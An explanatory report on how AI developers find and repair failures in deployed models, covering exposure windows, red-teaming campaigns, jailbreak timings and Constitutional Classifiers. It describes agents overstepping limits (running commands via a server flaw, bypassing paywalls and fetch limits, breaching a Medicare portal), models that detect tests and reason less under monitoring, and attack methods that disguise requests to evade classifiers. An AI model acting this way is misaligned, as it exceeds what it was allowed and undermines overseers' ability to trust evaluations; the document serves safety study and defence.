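# Failures in Deployed AI Models: Reporting and Repair After Release Compared with Prevention

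## What can go wrong after release, and how the delay is measured

Large language models are AI systems that write text and computer code on request. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer them to the public through websites and apps. Many recent models also work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and test it before release, but these steps miss some failures. A user may find wording that obtains help with a cyberattack, or an agent may submit an official form that it should have left alone. The developer can then change the running system to stop that failure (a patch), return to an earlier version (a rollback), or take the model offline (a withdrawal).

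Proactive prevention is whatever a developer does before a failure reaches anybody. It includes red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail so that the developer can fix the fault, and filters that block harmful exchanges. Reactive reporting begins after a failure, when someone notices it and tells the developer, who repairs it. The two overlap in practice, since retraining a filter after one report also stops the next person who tries the same thing. But a developer that relies on repair accepts that some harm will come first, and the amount depends on how long the repair takes and how much of the problem it removes.

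### Misuse and malfunction

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides AI risks into three categories, which the legal blog Inside Privacy summarises. They are malicious use, where someone sets out to cause harm with AI; malfunctions, where a system fails or operates outside its intended limits; and wider social effects, such as those on jobs. A developer can hope to repair problems in the first two categories, but patching a model does little about the third.

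People usually misuse a well-guarded model through a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow one unlocks only one or a few specific behaviours. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes an early universal jailbreak called "Do Anything Now", a text that users of the first ChatGPT could add to almost any question. It unlocked answers on hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and prohibited sexual content.

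*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder grade. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a "minor" jailbreak gets the model to answer only requests of that kind. By Anthropic's account, every jailbreak of its Claude Fable 5 model reported up to 30 June 2026 was minor. In one of them, researchers at Amazon got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. The US government responded to the report by placing export controls on Fable 5 three days after the model's release. While the government and Anthropic were still negotiating, CNAS described the jailbreak's severity as contested.

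Malfunctions need no attacker. One familiar kind is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right. The timeline of ChatGPT's releases in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) includes a rollback of OpenAI's GPT-4o model for this reason in spring 2025. Agents can fail in more concrete ways, because they act on other people's systems. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company sorted recent cases into four groups:

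- Claude, its model, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases minimal. In a more serious case in June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal containing private information, though they did not reach individuals' medical records (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the breach happened during internal training and evaluation. The Anthropic cases also come from evaluations and the company's own use. These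 cases are therefore good evidence of what agents can do when nobody is attacking them, and of how long such actions can go unnoticed, but they provide little evidence of how often paying customers would encounter the same problems.

The two kinds of failure also differ in who has a reason to report them. Someone with a working jailbreak wants it to keep working, so they have good reason not to report it. No one has the same reason to hide a malfunction, but it may go unnoticed. A user may be content with a model that flatters them, and a website's owner may never learn that a visitor was an AI agent.

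### The layers of safeguards

Developers combine several barriers, a strategy known as defence in depth. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends it against both misuse and malfunction. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. They also use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests, answers or the model's internal states and block what they classify as harmful. Access rules limit who may use which model. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 to the public, but gave Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. Developers also monitor for patterns of abuse after the event and can ban the accounts responsible. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces the usual picture of this arrangement, a stack of Swiss cheese slices in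 which one slice covers the holes in another.

Some failures still get past every layer of safeguards. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. According to CNAS, this is because a model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, and no finite set of examples defines that boundary exactly. Developers can compensate by blocking more requests, but this also blocks more harmless ones (false positives). Even a careful developer will therefore need some way to repair failures after release, so it is important to know how long a repair takes.

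### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from a failure's first appearance in use to the moment a fix is live. It has three parts:

T = time to notice + time to report + time to fix

The time to notice ends when somebody realises that the system has failed. The time to report ends when people who can change the system learn of the failure. The rest of the delay is the time to fix, which includes building the repair, testing it and switching it on.

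Any of the three can account for most of the delay. In the Australian case, Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that the breaches happened in June, and that OpenAI discovered them in August and told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, put the whole delay at almost three months. OpenAI found the breaches itself, so the slow report was the one to the owners of the websites. That delay did not hold up any change to the models, but it left a government unable to check its own systems for damage.

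Anthropic took even longer to notice one of its incidents. In January 2026 an early version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. The model's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left it online. Anthropic found the incident only in August, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), although the evidence had been in its own records for about seven months. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) had not covered the relevant set, which staff found while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first automated pass flagged, and the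 search found no other cases as severe.

With Fable 5, by contrast, the repair took longer than noticing and reporting the failure. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and the Amazon findings had reached the US government by 12 June, so noticing and reporting took three days at most. The repair, a retrained classifier, took until the end of the month. Few people could have used the jailbreak in the meantime, because Anthropic had suspended the model for everyone on 12 June. It did so because the export controls barred foreign nationals and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Suspending a model stops a failure without repairing it, but also takes the model away from every legitimate user.

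### Counting the failures

A long window on a little-used system may do less damage than a short one on a system that a billion people use. A simple formula puts the quantities together:

**E = v·p·T + v·p·(1−b)·R**

E is the number of failures that occur from the first appearance of the problem until the system goes out of use. The other letters stand for the following:

- v is the number of exchanges per day, an exchange being one request and its answer.
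- p is the share of exchanges that fail in the way in question.
- T is the exposure window in days.
- b is the share of failures that the fix stops, from 0 (useless) to 1 (complete).
- R is the number of days the system stays in use after the fix.

The first term counts failures before the fix, at v·p per day for T days. The second counts failures after the fix, when a fraction 1−b of the daily failures continues for R days. If the fix is perfect, the second term is zero and, for a given daily failure rate, the total depends only on T. Otherwise, failures after the fix outnumber those before it once (1−b)·R exceeds T.

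Suppose a service handles a billion exchanges a day and one in a million fails, which makes 1,000 failures a day. If a fix takes three days, 3,000 failures occur before it arrives, compared with 60,000 if it takes sixty days. A fix that stops 99% of the failures still leaves ten a day, which add up to another 3,000 over 300 days.

A billion exchanges a day is, if anything, a low figure for the largest services. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). By mid-2025, when ChatGPT had a little over 700 million weekly users, they were already sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second. The daily figure appears in UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a digest of *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025).

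The failure rate is harder to estimate, and it varies with the type of failure. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety documentation for its Mythos Preview model, reports results from the company's automated monitoring. Clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's outputs (two in a million), and attempts to get around restrictions appeared in at most 0.01% (a hundred in a million). These are upper limits for one model and cover only behaviour that the monitoring could detect, but they make one in a million a reasonable order of magnitude for a rare malfunction.

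For jailbreaks, p is the share of exchanges that are attacks multiplied by the share of attacks that obtain a harmful answer. Testers usually publish the second number, called the attack success rate, which can look alarming because it leaves out how rare attacks are. If one exchange in 100,000 is an attack and one attack in ten succeeds, p is one in a million.

The formula also treats p as constant. This is reasonable for an update that makes a model flatter its users, since it affects them from the first day. It is less accurate for a new jailbreak, which starts with one person and spreads as others learn of it. Most of the failures then fall late in the window, so cutting a week off the end prevents more failures than occur in an average week. After the fix, b may also fall over time as attackers look for variations that still work.

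### What software security lends, and where AI differs

Software companies have dealt with faults in released products for decades, and AI developers have borrowed many of their methods. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it only after a fix or an agreed delay. AI developers also issue patches, but a patch for an AI model is most often a retrained classifier rather than a corrected line of code.

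E counts each failure as one, whether it helps a novice with a textbook exercise or helps an expert attack a power grid. Severity scores, a more recent borrowing from software security, account for the difference in harm. Security teams have long rated software flaws on common scales such as CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* discusses its lessons for AI. After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic may raise the rating of a jailbreak that will take a long time to patch.

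The scale rates a jailbreak's danger relative to what attackers could already do. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have counted as serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. Counting failures is therefore only a first step, since the same count can represent very different levels of danger a few years apart.

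Large AI models differ from ordinary software mainly in how a fix reaches users. When a software company publishes a patch, each customer has to install it, and many put it off. Most people use a large AI model over the internet, on computers that the developer or a cloud partner runs. When the developer fixes a model hosted this way, the exposure window closes for all its users at once.

This advantage disappears with open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's files for anyone to download and run. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot change the copies people already have, so T has no end for a copy whose owner never updates it. The international experts found misuse of these models harder to prevent and to trace, according to a summary of their 2026 report by IISD, a sustainable-development institute.

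## Red teaming before release

Red teaming is the main way to look for failures before a model is launched. If the developer fixes a failure before launch, its exposure window is zero.

### The testers and their access

Most red-teaming campaigns combine company staff, hired contractors and government institutes. The institutes that appear most often are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which have voluntary agreements with OpenAI.

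Contractors usually work with something close to what a customer sees. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, browses the web and runs programs for its user. Its contractors used an unreleased version of the ordinary web interface, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.) AISI got much more. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company provided:

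- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- versions of the model with some guardrails removed
- its internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of its monitors, the AI models that decide whether an answer is safe to show
- the option of switching off some safeguards, to test the others separately

OpenAI also turned off account bans for AISI's testers. Real attackers have none of these advantages, and OpenAI thinks some of the same flaws would have been much harder for them to reach.

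### From finding to fix: the case of ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's main concern with ChatGPT Agent was biological weapons. The company and outside experts identified where a model could help an attacker most and wrote scoring rubrics for those points. Sixteen testers with relevant PhDs each chose a rubric and tried to get the model to score as high as possible on it. When they thought a set of conversations was unsafe, they submitted it for grading.

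The campaign produced 179 submissions. The testers considered 110 unsafe and flagged the other 69 as safe but worth examining, including 25 where the model had been too cautious with a harmless question. Only 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. In each of those cases, OpenAI either changed the system or decided, after manual review, that its policy allowed the content. Identifying a break was therefore partly a matter of judgement, and OpenAI, which built the model, made the final decision.

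A separate exercise tested whether ChatGPT Agent would help a novice. Contractors with a science background outside biology took one quiz using only search engines and another using ChatGPT Agent. On one topic, the average score was 45% without the agent and 51% with it. On the other, it was 38% without the agent and 37% with it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, so the study could have missed a modest one.

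AISI's work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. Over four rounds, starting with an older model called o3, AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to send the updated system back for more testing.

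During the collaboration, AISI's testing led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some repairs were ordinary engineering fixes for configurations that let harmful text enter or leave the product without triggering any moderation. In other cases, OpenAI changed how it enforced its usage rules or trained the classifiers further.

For the retest, OpenAI added borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version of its monitor had missed to the monitor's test set. The newer monitor caught 84% of the dangerous exchanges in this deliberately hard set, and about 35% of the exchanges it flagged were harmless. Without the monitor, the model gave a safe answer to 88% of the PhD testers' hardest prompts. If the model and the monitor failed independently, about 2% of such prompts would get past both (0.12 × 0.16). The real figure could well be higher, since an attacker looks for wording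 that defeats both.

The research organisation FAR.AI also spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT Agent. It found three partial vulnerabilities, which bypassed some layers of the safeguards but not all. It considered ChatGPT Agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested, but the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

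AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the release, questions the whole procedure because it is unclear how hard the next flaw is to find once OpenAI has fixed the ones testers found. AISI's experience gives a partial answer. By the end of the rapid rounds, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have led to a ban in normal use.

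AI Lab Watch doubts that bans would help much, because a banned user can open another account. OpenAI tested its enforcement process by sending it two days of red-team traffic. The process queued every active tester for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI can detect persistent attackers, but weaker evidence that it can keep them from returning.

Even after months of testing, OpenAI accepts that unknown universal jailbreaks may remain, and its case for releasing the product anyway relies partly on noticing and fixing problems afterwards. It expects that causing severe biological harm would take weeks or months of persistent use, which leaves time to ban the user or patch a jailbreak that has become public. This argument would be much weaker for a harm that an attacker could cause in a few hours.

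### How long it takes to break a model

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on two years of this work at AISI, Davies (2025) measured progress by how long the institute's team needed to find a universal jailbreak. The team needed about 10 minutes for one model and over 7 hours for another released six months later. The British government's announcement of the same result, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes it as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

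The team had broken every model it had tried. Among the latest models from different companies, this took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. The time also varied by type of harm. One model took about 5 hours to break for requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

Davies credits the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards. Some people had expected greater capability alone to make models resistant, since smarter models should see through more tricks. Davies tested this by comparing models' resistance in a public attack competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models did slightly better, but capability explained only about 10% of the variation (R² = 0.097). The gap between topics within a single model is arguably even better evidence, because the model is equally capable whichever topic the attacker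 chooses. It resisted longer on biology because its developer had targeted that area with measures such as separate classifiers and extra training.

Hours-to-break is, as Davies says, "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the testers as well as the model. The 10-minute break, for example, used a public attack that the team already knew. Attackers also improve, so a model that takes 7 hours to break today may be better protected than one that took 7 hours a year ago. And the metric covers only the time to the first success, after which other people may be able to reuse the attack in seconds.

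Luck also affects how long a break takes. If a team has the same chance of success in every minute it works, and two models are equally hard to break, the probability that the second takes at least k times as long as the first is 1/(1+k). A 42-fold gap (7 hours against 10 minutes) would arise by luck about 2% of the time, and a tenfold gap about 9% of the time. The improvement between generations is therefore probably real, but a ranking of companies based on one break each would be unreliable.

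### The tests of 2026

By 2026, AISI was testing models that could carry out long cyberattacks as agents. In April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not retest the final version to verify how well it worked.

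AISI's testers also found universal cyber jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but that AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. The testers found these jailbreaks even though OpenAI had run an unusually large automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. Developers and outside testers now do much of their searching with automated methods, which generate and refine attacks with little human effort.

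To red team Fable 5, Anthropic wrote a set of offensive cyber tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that it could attribute a failure to the safeguards rather than to a lack of skill (*System Card*, 2026). It called narrow jailbreaks task-specific and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it unlocked most or all cyber tasks.

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions on finding and exploiting software flaws; later, some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete one |
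| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 |
| Trajectory Labs (contractor) | Five days adapting an earlier attack, and about five more seeking a universal one | A working attack on a flaw in the Firefox browser and on several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
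| 10a Labs (contractor) | About 20 hours on ransomware | No successful jailbreak |

These results are encouraging, but the public bounty and most of the contractors' work targeted Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, rather than Fable 5 itself. Bounty participants also couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale or rewind a conversation after a block, as real attackers might. AISI warned against treating its times as a measure of Fable 5's relative robustness, because it had worked on a shortened schedule and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks.

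Red-teaming results also depend heavily on the definition of a break. Three days after launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI's jailbreak had worked within hours, but mainly on single questions, so it did not meet Anthropic's definition. CNAS suggests judging universality separately from depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one question, a conversation or a long agentic task. It also suggests considering how dangerous the unlocked material is and how many people could reproduce the attack. On this scheme, AISI's jailbreak was fairly broad but shallow, which is more informative than a yes or no on whether it was universal.

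In its later reports, Anthropic judges jailbreaks by severity. In September 2026, it said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same for that model. This is a narrower claim than having found no jailbreak at all. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic also temporarily set a wider safety margin while it worked on reducing false positives.

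### What a few thousand hours can miss

Suppose a malfunction affects one exchange in a million, the rate in the earlier example. The chance that it appears at least once in 100,000 representative tests is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 10%

A developer would need about three million tests to raise the chance of finding the failure to 95%. The failure would occur about 1,000 times on the first day of the service in that example, which handles a billion exchanges a day. Users will therefore often be the first to encounter rare malfunctions, however careful the developer has been.

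The comparison is less lopsided for jailbreaks, because testers attack on purpose and most users don't. If one exchange in 100,000 is an attack, the same service receives 10,000 attacks a day and matches the 100,000 attempts of the Fable 5 bounty in ten days. Testers may also be more skilled than the average attacker. But public attacks continue, and they draw on a wider range of people and ideas. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker announced a jailbreak only a few days after Fable 5 became public, although Anthropic disputes that it was a real one.

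Even expert testers with early access can miss serious flaws until after launch. OpenAI reports that CAISI studied ChatGPT Agent before its release, but found two new security vulnerabilities when it later tested the released product. CAISI first thought that attackers could not use them, but when it combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, the attack succeeded about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

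Finding a problem before release also does not prevent a failure if the developer releases the model anyway. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts and later rolled it back.

### Models that suspect a test

Tests are useful only if the model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use, and this has become harder to assume. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents evidence from the institute's testing before release. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that in 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The article adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

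The 96% figure comes from one model in one test. It counts runs in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, whether or not it concluded that it was or acted differently as a result. A rate this high also makes any effect on its behavior hard to measure, because the model did not raise the possibility in only 4% of runs, which leaves few for comparison.

Other evidence suggests that the problem is not limited to one model. In separate research on sabotage, AISI found that all the models it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real usage data when asked to. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网科技. Anthropic found significant rates of test awareness in Mythos 5, and the model's written reasoning did not show all of it, so counting written remarks can understate the problem. Anthropic's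 *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects tests for jailbreaks and malfunctions differently. If a tester gets a dangerous answer out of a model, the jailbreak is real even if the model suspected a test. Only refusals are in doubt, since a model might be more careful when it suspects a test. With malfunctions, the tester wants to know what the model does when nobody is checking, and a model that suspects a test may not show that behavior. Repeating the same test does not solve this problem.

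Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by giving the model believable data and tool responses, since inconsistencies can reveal that it is being tested. They can also monitor models during real work. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI runs fixed tests, monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour. Monitoring internal use can catch a failure before customers encounter it, but by then the model is already doing real work.

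## Classifiers that block harmful exchanges as they happen

A classifier examines every exchange while people are using the model, whereas red teaming examines a sample, mostly before launch. The classifier can stop a harmful answer partway through, so the exposure window is zero when it works.

Anthropic has published two generations of a design called Constitutional Classifiers and the results of several large attempts to break them. It developed the classifiers mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

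### From written rules to a working filter

The design starts with a list of rules in ordinary English, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The rules describe what to block and what to allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas. Listing the permitted topics helps keep the classifier from blocking every question that mentions a chemical.

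Anthropic then turns the rules into training examples, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers*:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover the categories in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. A second model removes examples in which the first one refused by accident.
3. Anthropic varies the examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
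4. An automated attacker adds new jailbreaks, which it writes from descriptions of existing techniques.
5. Anthropic mixes in harmless material from contractors, so that the classifier also learns what ordinary use looks like.

In the first version, Anthropic trained two classifiers on this data, one for requests and one for answers. The input classifier evaluates a whole request at once. The output classifier has to evaluate an answer before it is complete, because users expect to see the text as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

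Once the system has stopped an answer, it cannot take the decision back, so what matters is the highest score so far. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores after each token, the classifier's verdict after t tokens is

verdict = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_t)

Training on this maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects what the classifier learns. Anthropic therefore starts by training on the individual token scores and phases in the maximum.

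The threshold sets the balance between missed attacks and false positives. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers. They chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping extra refusals below fixed limits, such as half a percentage point on one set of public chatbot conversations. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

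### What the first version achieved

Anthropic tested the first version of its classifiers on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, including some designed to defeat classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 86% of them when it had only its refusal training, and to 4.4% when the classifiers were running. The classifiers increased the computation needed for each answer by 23.7%, and refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points.

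The 0.38-point rise in refusals is a rough estimate. It amounts to about 19 of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic did not find it statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry. The filter in this test covered only chemical weapons, but when Anthropic applied the same methods to its broader weapons rules, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

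The 86% figure comes from an unusually hard test, because the researchers had discarded any prompt that failed on a model with no safety training. On a random sample of prompts from human red teamers, the success rate was about 16% with no protection, probably because people had reworded the questions so heavily that the answers were no longer dangerous. Refusal training lowered the rate to 14%, adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. In both tests, refusal training alone stopped few attacks, and the classifiers stopped most of the rest.

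### Two public trials

Anthropic ran its first trial with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 actively participated over two months. They had to find a single technique that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A report could earn up to $15,000. Anthropic described the system's design to the participants. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more.

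The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, with a central estimate of 4,720 hours. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions. Nine reports contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, the most successful participant answered only six questions across all their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

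This is a strong result, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product, and a filter that blocks that much is much easier to defend. But the partial successes were probably less dangerous than their scores suggest, because the best reports mainly exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to contain some of the expected details.

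One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Developers therefore have to test the surrounding software as well as the classifier.

The second trial, a public challenge, ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. It had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a technique that Anthropic considered borderline. The other two needed several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The four shared $55,000.

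The two trials are hard to compare directly because they used different questions, prizes and feedback. In the challenge, an automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions, which is much slower and more difficult. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. On a live service, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and retrained the classifiers when it found a weakness. The challenge therefore tested prevention without any repair, which lasted five days against a few hundred motivated people.

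### Reading the question and answer together

Later testing of the first-generation design found 13 high-risk flaws in 695,000 attempts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, count a flaw as high-risk if a single attack gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Broadly, the attacks either scattered a harmful request through harmless-looking material or got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. Both approaches exploited the use of separate classifiers for requests and answers.

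These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, but it scored 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. The gap between those two scores is concerning because an attacker who keeps looking may find a disguise that lowers the score even less.

The researchers first replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. This roughly halved the rate of high-risk flaws per attempt, but the filter needed 50% more compute than the first generation. To reduce that, they put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it. This first classifier can flag too many exchanges, because flagged exchanges go to the stronger classifier instead of being refused immediately.

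In the final design, which Anthropic published in January 2026, the first check is a probe. At every token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent the text so far. A probe multiplies each activation (a) by a learned weight (w), adds the results together, and adds a constant (c):

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + c

A probe uses the model's internal activations to score each token, and a high score indicates a harmful exchange. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example using Google's Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Averaging the score over neighbouring tokens prevents one odd word from causing a false alarm.

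An exchange now goes through the filter in three steps:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing its answer. Over a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged about 5.5% of exchanges.
2. For those exchanges only, a stronger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the request and the answer together.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high. This happened to 0.05% of all traffic.

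More than 99% of the exchanges that the probe flagged went ahead as normal. Combining the probe's score with the classifier's works better than using either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| Design | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
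| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design uses about 1% as much computation as the model itself. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing it. They found only one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

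The new classifiers use far less compute, but the evidence that they are more robust is weaker. At the first generation's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% it measured for the original classifiers. But Cunningham and colleagues found that their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third.

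A bounty can also miss jailbreaks that more determined experts would find. In the bounty for the two-stage design without a probe, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in full detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that design, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Experts could well find them for the final design too. Attackers can also look for new ways to disguise a request or an answer. Anthropic lists training models to resist such disguises as future work.

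### Why most blocked exchanges are harmless

A refusal rate of 0.05% means a user loses about one exchange in 2,000. But harmful exchanges are so rare that nearly all blocked exchanges can still be harmless. For example, a service might handle a billion harmless exchanges and 1,000 harmful ones in a day. A filter that blocks 0.05% of the harmless exchanges and detects 95% of the harmful ones would block 500,000 harmless exchanges and catch 950 harmful ones.

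| Worked example | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless exchanges | 500,000 | 999,500,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Harmful exchanges | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The share of blocked exchanges that are harmful is

950 ÷ (950 + 500,000) ≈ 0.19%

or about one in 527. The traffic figures are assumptions, and the 95% comes from Anthropic's tests on computer-generated jailbreaks, so a real service could do better or worse. The basic result is not very sensitive to them, however. If harmful exchanges were ten times as common, they would still make up only about one in 54 of those blocked.

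A developer therefore can't treat a single block as evidence that somebody is dangerous. Banning people after one block would ban hundreds of innocent people for each attacker, and no team could review half a million exchanges a day by hand. Several blocks on the same account are stronger evidence, although a chemistry teacher might also trigger the filter every week. For half of the blocked exchanges to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to be about one in a million, more than 500 times lower than it is.

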